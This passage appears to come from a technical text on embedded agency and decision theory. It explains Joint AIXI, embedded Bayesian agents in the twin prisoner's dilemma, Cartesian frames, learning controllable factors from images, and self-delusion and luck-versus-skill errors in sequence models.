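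Giving every action at least a small probability avoids dividing by zero, but the agent's estimate of what an unlikely action would lead to can still be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end in disaster because of that damage. If this is why it goes left, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

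A designer can instead make the agent try each action occasionally and unpredictably, so that it sees the real results. This often works, but Demski and Garrabrant give an exception. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a small chance of a random theft, but wouldn't hire a guard who steals routinely. A guard that learned from its random thefts would therefore misjudge the results of stealing on purpose.

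People have no trouble choosing a ten-dollar bill over a five. Someone who knows she will take the ten can still see that the other bill is worth five dollars, even if she thinks she would have to be blind to choose it. When we compare possible agents for a problem, we picture the world with a gap in it and ask what would happen if different agents filled the gap. Demski and Garrabrant point out that making this gap is most of the work. An agent inside the world can't simply observe where it ends and everything else begins.

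### AIXI and Joint AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has this division built in. It is a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to act in any computable environment. At each step it outputs an action and receives a *percept*, which is an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could take its actions as input and produce its percepts. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. AIXI then plans ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

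AIXI assigns no probabilities to its own actions. It treats them as free inputs, so an unexpected percept changes its beliefs about the environment, but an action does not. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who has to understand the game but is not a character in it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine what happens without this separation. Their *Joint AIXI* treats the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence, and its hypotheses are programs that could have produced all of it. It still chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but it weights its hypotheses differently:

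- AIXI: weight of hypothesis i ∝ priorᵢ × P(percepts | actions, i)
- Joint AIXI: weight of hypothesis i ∝ priorᵢ × P(percepts and actions | i)

For Joint AIXI, "actions" includes the one it is now considering. Suppose an AIXI-style agent and a Joint-AIXI-style agent each have the same two hypotheses, which they consider equally likely. Under one, the agent presses the left button 90% of the time and the reward is always 1. Under the other, the agent presses it 10% of the time and the reward is always 0. The button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. The AIXI-style agent expects a reward of 0.5 from each button. The joint agent expects 0.9 from the left button and 0.1 from the right, because it treats pressing left as evidence for the hypothesis in which the reward is 1.

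Conditioning on an act, as evidential decision theory (EDT) does, resembles Cheryl giving up bananas to avoid the news that a migraine is coming. Trained sequence models can also mistake their own outputs for evidence about the world.

Joint AIXI has a more basic difficulty with learning. Suppose the agent picks 0 or 1 on each turn, and its reward is the number it picked. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some endless sequences of actions, Joint AIXI never fully learns this simple pattern. However many matches it has seen, its confidence that the next reward will match keeps dropping below some fixed level short of certainty, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks towards zero. The probability AIXI gives to the whole run stays above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are, because one of its hypotheses is the program that copies the action into the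 reward, and no actions are evidence against that program.

No program could generate the sequences of actions that cause this failure. But Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses, so none of them is guaranteed to describe its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore allow for such sequences by assuming that an adversary picks the actions. It is not known whether Joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence itself, so the theorem doesn't show that it would do badly in practice.

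*Normalisation* partly repairs this problem. Some of the programs that Joint AIXI considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. For example, if the agent gives 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.2 to a reward of 0, normalisation changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. The agent's probability for the correct next percept then approaches 1 in every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is still open.

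They also describe a mixture that keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts. It gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI would, so it doesn't fail on the copying environment. The agent can then consider hypotheses about itself without treating its own actions as evidence for them.

### Agents that include themselves in the world

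Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, make the opposite choice and design their *embedded Bayesian agents* to update on their own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that contains the agent's policy and its environment, including any other agents. The agent uses these hypotheses to predict what it will do next and what it will perceive if it takes a given action.

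The simplest version of the agent ignores its predictions of its own actions when it plans, and looks for the best policy given its model of the percepts. More practical versions plan only a few steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own actions after that. As they learn that they tend to make improvements, they come to expect more of them.

What sets these agents apart is *functional similarity*, the extent to which an agent's policy carries information about its environment. Two AI systems built from the same base model will tend to act alike, and so may two systems that arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity within a universe by

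S = log [ w(policy and environment) / (w(policy) × w(environment)) ],

where w is the agent's prior probability. S is zero if the agent considers the pairing exactly as likely as it would be by coincidence. If S is zero for every universe, the agent's beliefs are *decoupled*, and it behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian agent that keeps itself out of its model. So it isn't enough for an agent to predict its own actions. Its choices change only if it also thinks that those actions carry information about something else.

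### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. The table shows what the agent receives.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A decoupled agent assigns the same probability q to its twin cooperating, whether or not the agent itself cooperates. Cooperating has an expected value of 2q, and defecting has an expected value of 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, which is always higher by 1. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each.

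An embedded agent lets the probability depend on its own move. Suppose it gives a probability α to the other player being an exact copy, and otherwise thinks that the other player cooperates independently with probability q. If it cooperates, the probability that the other player does too is α + (1 − α)q. If it defects, this falls to (1 − α)q. The expected values are:

- Cooperate: 2α + 2(1 − α)q
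- Defect: 1 + 2(1 − α)q

Cooperating is better if α is more than one half. If the agent is certain that it faces a copy, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so both cooperate.

The agents may also discover that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical embedded agents that play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither is trying to build a reputation. If α, the probability they initially give to the other player being a copy, is low, both defect at first. Each round in which they make the same move is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that an independently picked policy would have defected in every round so far. The probability that the other player is a copy is then α / (α + (1 − α)m). If α is 0.2, this rises above one half once m falls below 0.25, and both agents cooperate from then on. But if they give a probability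 of 0.3 to an independent player always defecting, m never falls below 0.3 and they defect forever.

The embedded agent risks mistaking a stranger for a copy of itself. If it cooperates and the stranger defects, it gets 0 instead of 1. In the repeated game it makes this mistake only once, since the first mismatch proves that the other player isn't a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues say that two cooperating agents of this kind are in an *embedded equilibrium*. Each agent's policy is the best one given what changing its move would indicate about the other player, and all the agents make the same assumptions about what such a change would indicate. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard idea of stability in game theory, an agent that considers changing its move holds the other players' policies fixed. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an embedded equilibrium here but never a Nash equilibrium.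 In a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, agents can make different assumptions, as long as each agent's beliefs match what actually happens.

All this depends on the agent's predictions becoming accurate, which requires a *grain of truth*. The agent must assign positive probability to the universe it is in, which includes the agent. This condition is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on its list of hypotheses. Adding the policy to the list may change how the agent behaves, and the list would then lack the new policy. Joint AIXI is not guaranteed to have a grain of truth, because its own behaviour is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses.

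Meulemans and colleagues solve this by giving every program on the list access to an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. In one version, the oracle reports the predictions of a mixture of programs that can also consult it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists, so agents that use the oracle can predict one another without an endless regress of predictions about predictions.

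### What removing the partition buys, and what it costs

The embedded agents gain a point each in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and they can also learn faster. An agent's total prediction error is at most the negative logarithm of the prior probability it gave to the true universe. If describing one policy takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated policies takes about 2,000, but describing two identical ones takes little more than 1,000. An agent that allows for this similarity has a much lower limit on its total error when it faces a copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, averaged over its own prior, this agent predicts at least as well as one that ignores the similarity. It may learn more slowly in universes where the pairing of policy and environment is less likely than it would be by chance.

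A causal theorist can accept all of this about prediction and still defect because her move doesn't cause the twin's, the same reasoning that leads her to take both boxes. Meulemans and colleagues agree that neither move causes the other, but they argue that CDT suits an agent that acts on a system from outside, whereas an embedded agent's decision is an event in the universe it is predicting. But Cheryl's decision to eat a banana is also an event in the universe, and it still doesn't give her a migraine. Being part of the world therefore doesn't settle whether an agent should treat evidence as if it were influence. Meulemans and colleagues also give a more practical reason for their view, which is that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

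Agents can also cooperate without including themselves in their models. Meulemans and colleagues describe a decoupled agent that doesn't know how its environment works and considers the hypothesis that the environment copies its move. If it gives this hypothesis enough weight at the start, it ends up cooperating with its twin, as the embedded agent does. But it does so because it falsely believes that its own cooperation causes the twin's.

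The embedded agent avoids that false belief, but it faces the zero-divided-by-zero problem again. Once both twins always cooperate, the probability of defecting is zero, so the agent has no defined belief about what would happen if it defected. Meulemans and colleagues fill this gap by giving mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε, then letting ε shrink to zero. For every positive ε, the twin defects whenever the agent does, so cooperating is better. But one could instead assign probability ε to the agent defecting while the twin cooperates. Defecting would then be worth 3, and cooperating would no longer be the best move. Both assignments fit everything the agents have observed, so someone has to decide whether the twin's move varies with the agent's. A partition between controllable and uncontrollable factors would have answered that question.

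The gap can be much worse when the agent must also learn what rewards its actions bring. An agent may believe that any departure from its usual behaviour will be disastrous, and so never find out that it is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, can be a subjective equilibrium for agents with suitable beliefs of this kind. Ordinary agents have this problem too, but an embedded agent can also develop it by treating its own departure from habit as evidence that it is in a bad universe. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which goes left because it believes only a broken machine would go right, reasons similarly. Random exploration could correct the belief, but it could also disable the agent.

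The oracle is also a drawback, because no real computer could run it. A practical approximation would probably lose the grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues don't know how much of the benefit would survive. Their guarantee of mutual prediction also requires every agent to use the same oracle, so the agents' predictions agree partly because they share a source that fixed the answers in advance. Two agents built separately by different companies would not share such a source.

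## Defining and learning what an agent can control

Every calculation so far has started from a list of the agent's options, such as taking one box or two. To write such a list for a new agent, we need to know what counts as an option. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if she pleases. David Lewis added that her options are the most specific propositions of this kind. If she can raise her left hand or her right, "raise a hand" isn't one of her options, because "raise the left hand" is more specific.

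In *What are our options?*, Schwarz objects that Lewis's definition lets an agent's options include facts that have nothing to do with her. Suppose she can raise her hand at will. Since Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, raising her hand also makes it true that she raises her hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This conjunction is more specific than "she raises her hand", so it replaces that proposition as her option. The same applies to everything else she could do, so all her options entail that Caesar crossed the Rubicon.

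Including Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon in an agent's option causes trouble if she isn't sure he crossed. Suppose she is on a quiz show, where raising her hand is a bet that he did. If the option of raising her hand already includes his crossing, she can't lose the bet, so raising her hand ranks as her best option no matter how unsure she is.

Her lack of influence on Caesar is not enough to exclude the combined statement from her options, because the same rule would also exclude raising her hand. "She raises her hand" is logically equivalent to "she has a hand, and either she has no hand or she raises it", and her choice has no influence on whether she has a hand.

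In Schwarz's own solution, an agent's options may not entail anything outside her control unless she is certain that it is true. Her options are the most specific propositions she can make true within this limit. On the quiz show, she therefore has to consider raising her hand both in case Caesar crossed and in case he didn't. Jeffrey and others had instead required the agent to be certain that she can make the option true. Schwarz replies that if we look only at her beliefs, flying might be the right choice under decision theory for someone who wrongly thinks she can fly.

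### Cartesian frames

A *Cartesian frame* takes the agent's options as given and describes what they allow it to bring about. It is a table with a row for each option, a column for each way the environment could be, and the resulting possible world in each cell. It is written as a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of options, E is the set of environments, and a · e is the world in row a and column e. The cells contain worlds rather than utilities because the theory describes what an agent could do, not what it should do.

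A property, such as "the agent has an umbrella", corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines four terms:

- A property is *ensurable* if it is true in every cell of at least one row.
- It is *preventable* if it is false in every cell of at least one row.
- It is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- It is *observable* if, for any two options a and b, the agent also has an option that gives the same result as a wherever the property turns out true and the same result as b wherever it turns out false.

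This sense of "controllable" is much stricter than the one we have used so far, in which even a slight influence is enough, so we will call it "fully controllable". Passing the exam is controllable for the student but not fully controllable, because she can't guarantee a pass by studying or a fail by not studying.

The columns of a decision table can serve the same purpose as Schwarz's condition. If Caesar stays on his side of the Rubicon in one column, no row guarantees both that the woman raises her hand and that Caesar crossed. If she is certain that he crossed, we can leave that column out.

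Now consider an agent that is deciding about an umbrella:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Suppose first that the agent has only the top two options. Having an umbrella is fully controllable, since the first row guarantees it and the second rules it out. Rain isn't controllable, since each row contains a rainy world and a sunny one. Rain isn't observable either, because the agent has no option that works like "carry it" in the rain and like "leave it" in the sun.

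The third row is that option, but adding it isn't enough. The definition applies to every pair of options in either order, so the agent must also be able to go without the umbrella in the rain and carry it in the sun. Rain becomes observable only when the table has all four rows. Rohin Shah, who summarized the theory in the *Alignment Newsletter*, calls this test very black-or-white, since an agent fails it if even one conditional option is missing, including a perverse one like carrying the umbrella only in the sun.

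The new rows also give the agent more control. It can now guarantee that the umbrella matches the weather or guarantee that it doesn't, so the match is fully controllable even though the rain is not.

### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves that no property can be both fully controllable and observable in the same frame, provided the frame has at least one column. To see why, suppose that in some column an observable property is true under option a and false under option b. Because the property is observable, the agent must have an option that amounts to "if the property is true, do b; if it is false, do a". If the property is true when the agent takes this option in that column, the result must match b's, which makes the property false. If it is false, the result must match a's, which makes it true. Both cases are contradictions,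 so an observable property must be true throughout each column or false throughout it.

A fully controllable property is true everywhere in one row and false everywhere in another, so every column contains both and the property can't be observable. According to *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020), the only exceptions are frames in which the agent has options but the environment has no columns. It also follows that anything an agent can both ensure and observe is inevitable, meaning true in every world in the frame.

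The proof shows that if a property is observable, the agent's choice makes no difference to it in any column, so the agent cannot control it even in the weak sense. A property the agent cannot control may also be unobservable. An agent with only the top two umbrella options, for example, can neither influence the rain nor observe it. Other properties are unobservable but controllable in the weak sense only. In the student's repaired table, whether she passes depends on her choice only in the middle column.

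"Observe" is used here in an unusual sense: an agent observes something if it can make its choice depend on that thing. A bystander with only one option therefore counts as observing everything, because any conditional policy built from a single option is just that option. An agent whose choice determines everything observes nothing that could have turned out otherwise, however good its sensors are.

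People often control something and later observe it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to a single frame. *Time in Cartesian Frames* gives an example in which Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe picks the second and Yosef picks the third. If the rows are Yosef's plans for the whole game, he can't observe Zoe's digit, because he can't make his first digit depend on it. After he picks the first digit, we can draw a new frame that treats that digit as part of the environment. In the new frame, he no longer controls the first digit, but he can observe Zoe's. As an agent moves through time in this way, it can still observe everything it could before, and possibly more, but it can't gain full control of anything new.

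### The meteor, and who draws the table

Suppose we add a third column to the umbrella table, in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent comes into existence. Every cell in this column contains the same world, "meteor". The agent no longer fully controls anything, because it can't prevent a property that is true in the meteor world or ensure one that is false there. It can no longer guarantee that it has an umbrella, only that it has one unless the meteor hits.

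The remedy is to *assume* there is no meteor by deleting its column. Under that assumption, the agent fully controls whether it has an umbrella. Full control almost always requires an assumption like this, because a frame contains no probabilities and one column for a far-fetched event is enough to remove all full control. The agent has control in the weak sense even with the meteor column in place, because its choice still determines whether it has an umbrella in the other two columns.

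The modeller decides which columns to delete and also chooses the rest of the frame. AIXI has a fixed boundary between agent and environment, but we can draw many frames over the same worlds. In one of Rohin Shah's examples, Alice and Bob can each press a red button. If we treat them as a team, the team fully controls whether someone presses it. If Alice alone is the agent, Bob is part of her environment, so she can ensure that someone presses the button but can't prevent it.

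What an agent can observe also depends on how much detail we use to describe the worlds. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI has to say whether a number is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, or answer without thinking and stay cool. The AI can observe whether the number is prime if we describe the worlds only by the number and the answer, but not if we also record its temperature. To observe it then, the AI would need an option with exactly the same result as saying "yes" without thinking when the number is prime, and "no" without thinking when it isn't. It has no such option, because it would have to stay cool, and it gets hot when it works out which answer to give.

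Cartesian frames don't settle Newcomb's problem. Garrabrant and colleagues use the contents of the opaque box as the columns, but we could also use "forecast right" and "forecast wrong". The theory allows both frames and gives no reason to prefer either. Rohin Shah also notes that we shouldn't expect it to provide a method for finding an agent inside a neural network.

### Learning the division from data

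A robot with a camera receives a grid of pixels. It isn't told what the factors are or which ones it can influence. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and knowing what it can influence would help. For example, if a taxi firm earns more on rainy days whatever its software does, the software may wrongly attribute the extra income to its own decisions.

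*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) uses a *Partially Controllable Markov Decision Process*, which splits the state into controllable variables and variables whose evolution the agent's actions can't affect. The uncontrollable variables are often the random ones, while the rest respond to actions in a fairly predictable way. An algorithm can therefore treat the two parts differently, but someone has to specify which variables belong to each part.

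*From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026) presents Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), a method that learns controllable factors from images. The paper's example is a desk lamp with one switch that turns it on and off and another that changes the colour of its light. Both kinds of change also happen occasionally when no switch is pressed. By comparing what happens after pressing the power switch with what happens after doing nothing, an agent can pick out "on or off" as one factor, and the same comparison for the other switch picks out the colour. Neither switch affects the lamp's weight or shape.

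ACF makes this comparison with a ratio of probabilities. Let x be the current image, x′ the next one, a an action and a₀ the action of doing nothing. Suppose a affects only factor j of the underlying state s. All the other factors change just as they would have if the agent had done nothing, so they cancel out:

log [ P(x′ | x, a) / P(x′ | x, a₀) ] = log [ P(s′ⱼ | s, a) / P(s′ⱼ | s, a₀) ].

Suppose the lamp is off. Pressing the power switch turns it on 95% of the time, and without a press it comes on 5% of the time. If the lamp comes on, the power factor has a ratio of 95/5, or 19. The colour is equally likely to change whether or not the switch is pressed, so its ratio is 1 and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.

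In ACF, a neural network compresses each image into a few numbers, called the learned variables. The network is trained to distinguish the effects of each action from those of doing nothing, identify which action came between two images, and pick the real next image from among decoys. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the learned variables match the true controllable factors, apart from their order and scale, under four conditions. The image must fully determine the state, each factor must respond to at least one action, and the model must have learned the dynamics correctly. Each action must also change at most one learned variable. They conjecture that training encourages this last condition.

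They tested ACF and three other methods on simple simulated worlds. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger around a five-by-five grid. In FourRooms, an agent moves and turns in a building with four rooms, and in MiniGrid-DoorKey it needs a key to open a door. Grid2D, the easiest, has only a position in two dimensions. The table shows the average share of each true factor's variation that the matching learned variable explained, after correcting for correlations among the factors. A perfect score is 1.

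| | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | 0.996 | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.494 |
| GCL, which also learns by contrasts | 0.982 | 0.151 | 0.532 | 0.402 |
| DMS, which looks for sparse dependencies | 0.632 | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.220 |
| Markov, which doesn't try to separate factors | 0.521 | 0.081 | 0.281 | 0.128 |

ACF has the highest score in every world, with its largest lead in FourRooms. There, the effect of moving forward depends on which way the agent is facing, so the same action changes different factors at different times. DMS assumes one set of dependencies for all situations and struggles to learn anything. Taxi is hard because the passenger can move only when the taxi does.

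The DoorKey result is weaker than it looks in the table. Each learned variable should carry information about only one factor, but in ACF's worst case a variable explained 0.71 of the variation in a factor it wasn't matched with. This was the worst leakage of the four methods, although the estimate is imprecise. In a separate set of DoorKey runs, the full method scored 0.57. Removing the comparison between acting and doing nothing lowered the score only to 0.51, which is within the margin of error, whereas removing the task of picking out the next image lowered it to 0.20. Much of ACF's success on DoorKey therefore seems to come from learning to predict well.

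The learned factors were still useful for planning. In Taxi, planners that used ACF's variables did better than those that used any other learned variables, and only planners with factors chosen by hand by an expert did better. GCL's variables gave slightly more accurate predictions than ACF's but worse plans, perhaps because GCL's variables left out something that mattered for the task.

### What a learned division misses

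ACF can only find influence that shows up in its data. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues collected 150,000 steps for each experiment and made sure they covered the possible states and actions. Records of real work are rarely so thorough. If the travel assistant learned from bookings in which nobody had joined a waiting list, the data would contain no evidence that it could do anything about a full flight, which would seem to open up or stay full by itself.

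ACF can also miss delayed effects, because it relies on an action's effect being visible immediately. Suppose the assistant emails a conference organiser, who asks the other participants and changes the date a week later. Just after the email is sent, the only difference from doing nothing is the sent message, so the assistant would learn that it controls its outbox but not that it can change the conference date. It might still discover this if the date were among the factors it tracks and it also learned how those factors affect one another, so that it could follow the chain from the email to the organiser to the date.

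A method designed to find controllable factors may leave out others that the agent needs. In DoorKey, the door stays in one place throughout each episode. The agent can't move it but has to know where it is to open it. ACF isn't designed to separate out this factor, while DMS partly identified it despite doing worse overall. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025), an earlier version of the ACF paper, acknowledges that some relevant variables can't be controlled in one step, or at all.

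*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) identifies the hardest case as a factor that affects the reward but the agent can neither control nor predict. A traffic light that changed at random would be an example. A method that keeps only what the agent can control would drop the light, and so would one that keeps only what the agent can predict. Only its effect on the reward distinguishes the light from irrelevant noise. A driver must be able to stop on red and go on green, which makes the light a typical observable in Garrabrant's sense. Since nothing observable in this sense can depend on the agent's choice, an agent that remembered only what it could control would lose everything it should respond to.

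A learned division also doesn't indicate what the agent is permitted to change. If past assistants had always left meeting times alone, a new one trained on their records would have no evidence that it could change them. It would treat the time of the Lisbon meeting as fixed, like fog, and behave as the traveller wanted, but only because it didn't know it could move the meeting. Once it had moved a single meeting, by accident or as an experiment, a method like ACF could correctly add meeting times to the things the assistant can control.

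## Sequence models that confuse acting with observing

The new travel assistant learned from records of earlier assistants at work. A designer can use such records more directly by training a model to predict them and then letting it act on its own predictions. A *sequence model* reads the beginning of a sequence and gives a probability for each possible next item. Language models do this with text. If the sequences record an expert's actions and observations, the model learns

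P(next action | past actions, past observations).

To run the model as an agent, we draw an action from this distribution, carry it out, add the action and its result to the sequence, and repeat.

The model's own actions now appear where the expert's used to be. This matters because experts often act on information that the records leave out. A doctor's notes may list a prescription but not the rash that prompted it. A model that reads the prescription can rightly infer that the patient probably had a rash. But if the model writes the prescription itself, it then reads that prescription as part of the same notes and infers a rash that nobody saw.

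*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *self-delusion* for a sequence model's mistake of treating its own actions as evidence. Sequence models do this by accident, whereas Meulemans and colleagues designed their embedded agents to do it.

### The prize and the frog

In Ortega and colleagues' simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. Both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. We train a model on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that someone opens, and o what they find.

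The model predicts the expert very well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and this prediction is always right.

Now we let the model choose. It still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this choice, it reasons as it would about the expert:

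P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

The agent is now certain that it will find the prize. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. In reality, it will find a frog half the time.

If we treat the choice as an intervention, it reveals nothing about where the prize is:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2.

The probability of finding the prize is therefore also 1/2, which is correct.

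After the box is open, the agent can also learn from what it finds. The two ways of updating are:

- Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The term that drops out is P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if the prize were in box θ. A choice is good evidence about where the prize is if the expert made it, but no evidence if the model did. AIXI leaves out the same kind of term when it weighs its hypotheses, while Joint AIXI keeps it.

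The last term stays in both formulas, so an agent that intervenes still learns from the results of its actions. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it concludes that the prize is in box 2. The agent that conditions can't conclude anything, because the expert never finds a frog. Both locations get a weight of zero, and the formula divides zero by zero.

The two formulas agree if the model can see where the prize is before it chooses. Self-delusion is therefore a more serious problem when the observations reveal less of what the expert knew.

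### Losing and growing more confident

Ortega and colleagues also tested a game with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model doesn't know which arm is best, so it starts by giving each a 0.2 probability of being the best.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on the pull, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best by 0.6/0.1, or 6. The loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. Together they double the odds, so the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Two more losing pulls of the same arm would raise it to 0.67. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, only the loss counts as evidence, and the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.08 after the first pull.

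Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, with 20 rounds per run. Two of the three runs with conditioning settled on a wrong arm, while all three with intervening came to favour the best arm. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains their results.

The same thing can happen with text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it was. The model has learned this pattern, so its next sentences may treat its guess as a fact.

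### What the remedy requires

To apply the intervention formula, we need to know what causes what. Suppose a host waits for the player to open a box and secretly puts the prize inside it. The records would look the same as before, with a prize in every box the player opened. But now the choice determines where the prize is, so the model should be certain of finding it. We can't tell the two cases apart from these records, however many we have. Someone has to specify whether the choice can influence the prize's location, which is how Skyrms separates K factors from C factors.

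Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*, a way to train a model to treat its own actions as interventions. During training, the model acts, and the expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what they would have done at that point. The training penalizes the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, whatever the model did. The model's own actions don't depend on the hidden facts during this training, so it learns not to infer anything about those facts from its actions.

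This requires an expert who can respond to what the model does. Recordings aren't enough, because once the model departs from a recording, the rest of that recording no longer applies. We could switch to a recording that begins with the model's action, but the hidden facts in that one might be different. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2021, and pointed out that more recordings of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

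Designers often steer a sequence model by giving it a desired result and asking which actions go with it. This repeats the fault, because the designer's choice of goal isn't evidence about the hidden facts either. Suppose a courier's motorway route takes 20 minutes on clear days and 60 minutes on busy ones, which are equally common, while a back road always takes 30. The courier can't tell in advance which kind of day it is. If we ask a model of past deliveries for a 20-minute trip, it will return the motorway, because every 20-minute trip in the records took the motorway on a clear day. But asking for a fast trip doesn't make a clear day more likely, so the motorway still takes 40 minutes on average, 10 more than the back road.

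### Luck taken for skill

A model with self-delusion treats its own choice as evidence about something it can't influence. A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat an outcome it can't influence as the result of its choices. Agents that learn from their best past results are prone to this second mistake, since some of those results were due to luck.

An episode's *return* is the total reward it brings. A *return-conditioned policy* learns from recorded episodes to predict each action, given what has happened so far and the episode's return. To use it, we specify a high return, and it chooses actions consistent with that return. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that applied the architecture behind language models to recorded episodes, popularized this approach.

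*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between two actions. The first yields 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 1. The second always yields 10. If we ask a return-conditioned policy for 100, the highest return in its training data, it chooses the first action, because only that action ever yielded 100. The policy can't control whether the action yields 100 again, so its expected return is 1 when it could have had 10.

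The policy can go wrong even when the prizes are the same size. Suppose one arm of a slot machine pays out 90% of the time and another pays out 10%, but the people in the records pulled the better arm only 10% of the time. Wins on the better arm then make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the recorded pulls, and wins on the worse arm make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. If we ask for a win, the policy therefore picks each arm half the time. It wins 50% of the time, when always pulling the better arm would win 90%.

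### The dichotomy of control method

Yang and colleagues' remedy, which takes its name from the Stoic idea, replaces the return with a learned summary of how an episode went, written z. The policy predicts each action from the history, the current state and z. The summary may contain information about what the agent will do later, but not about chance events. If sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the action and rₜ the reward, it must satisfy

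MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0.

MI stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Under the constraint, z adds no information about the reward or the next state once we know the history, the state and the action. In the two-action example, z can distinguish episodes that used the gamble from those that took the sure 10, but it can't distinguish a lucky gamble from an unlucky one.

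The method also learns a value function V(z), which estimates the average return of episodes with summary z. It would give the gamble a value of 1 and the safe action a value of 10. To act, the method samples many summaries, picks the one with the highest value and follows the policy for that summary.

An earlier approach limited how much information about the future the summary could contain. Yang and colleagues argue that a limit tight enough to keep out information about luck also removes useful information about the agent's later actions.

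They prove that their method is *consistent*, meaning that V(z) equals the average return the policy gets when run with z. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions have the same probabilities in the records as in the real environment, that the policy and value function fit the records perfectly, that the summary satisfies the constraint exactly, and that z occurs in the records.

The proof compares how often an episode with summary z occurs in the records with how often it would occur if we ran the policy. Both frequencies are products of the probabilities of the episode's actions, rewards and transitions. The constraint lets us drop z from the reward and transition probabilities, which then match the environment's by the first assumption. The action probabilities match the policy's by the second assumption. Each episode is therefore equally frequent in both cases, so the average returns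 are the same.

In practice, the constraint holds only approximately. A second network tries to use z to pick out the real rewards and next states, and the training penalizes summaries that help it succeed.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task:

- On the slot machine above, it came close to the best possible result for every set of payout rates they tried. The return-conditioned policy remained indifferent between the arms.
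- In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery grid and may slide sideways. When the records came from fairly good play, the new method, the Decision Transformer and the earlier summary method did about equally well. With worse records, the new method did best. With the worst, the other two were hardly better than plain imitation.
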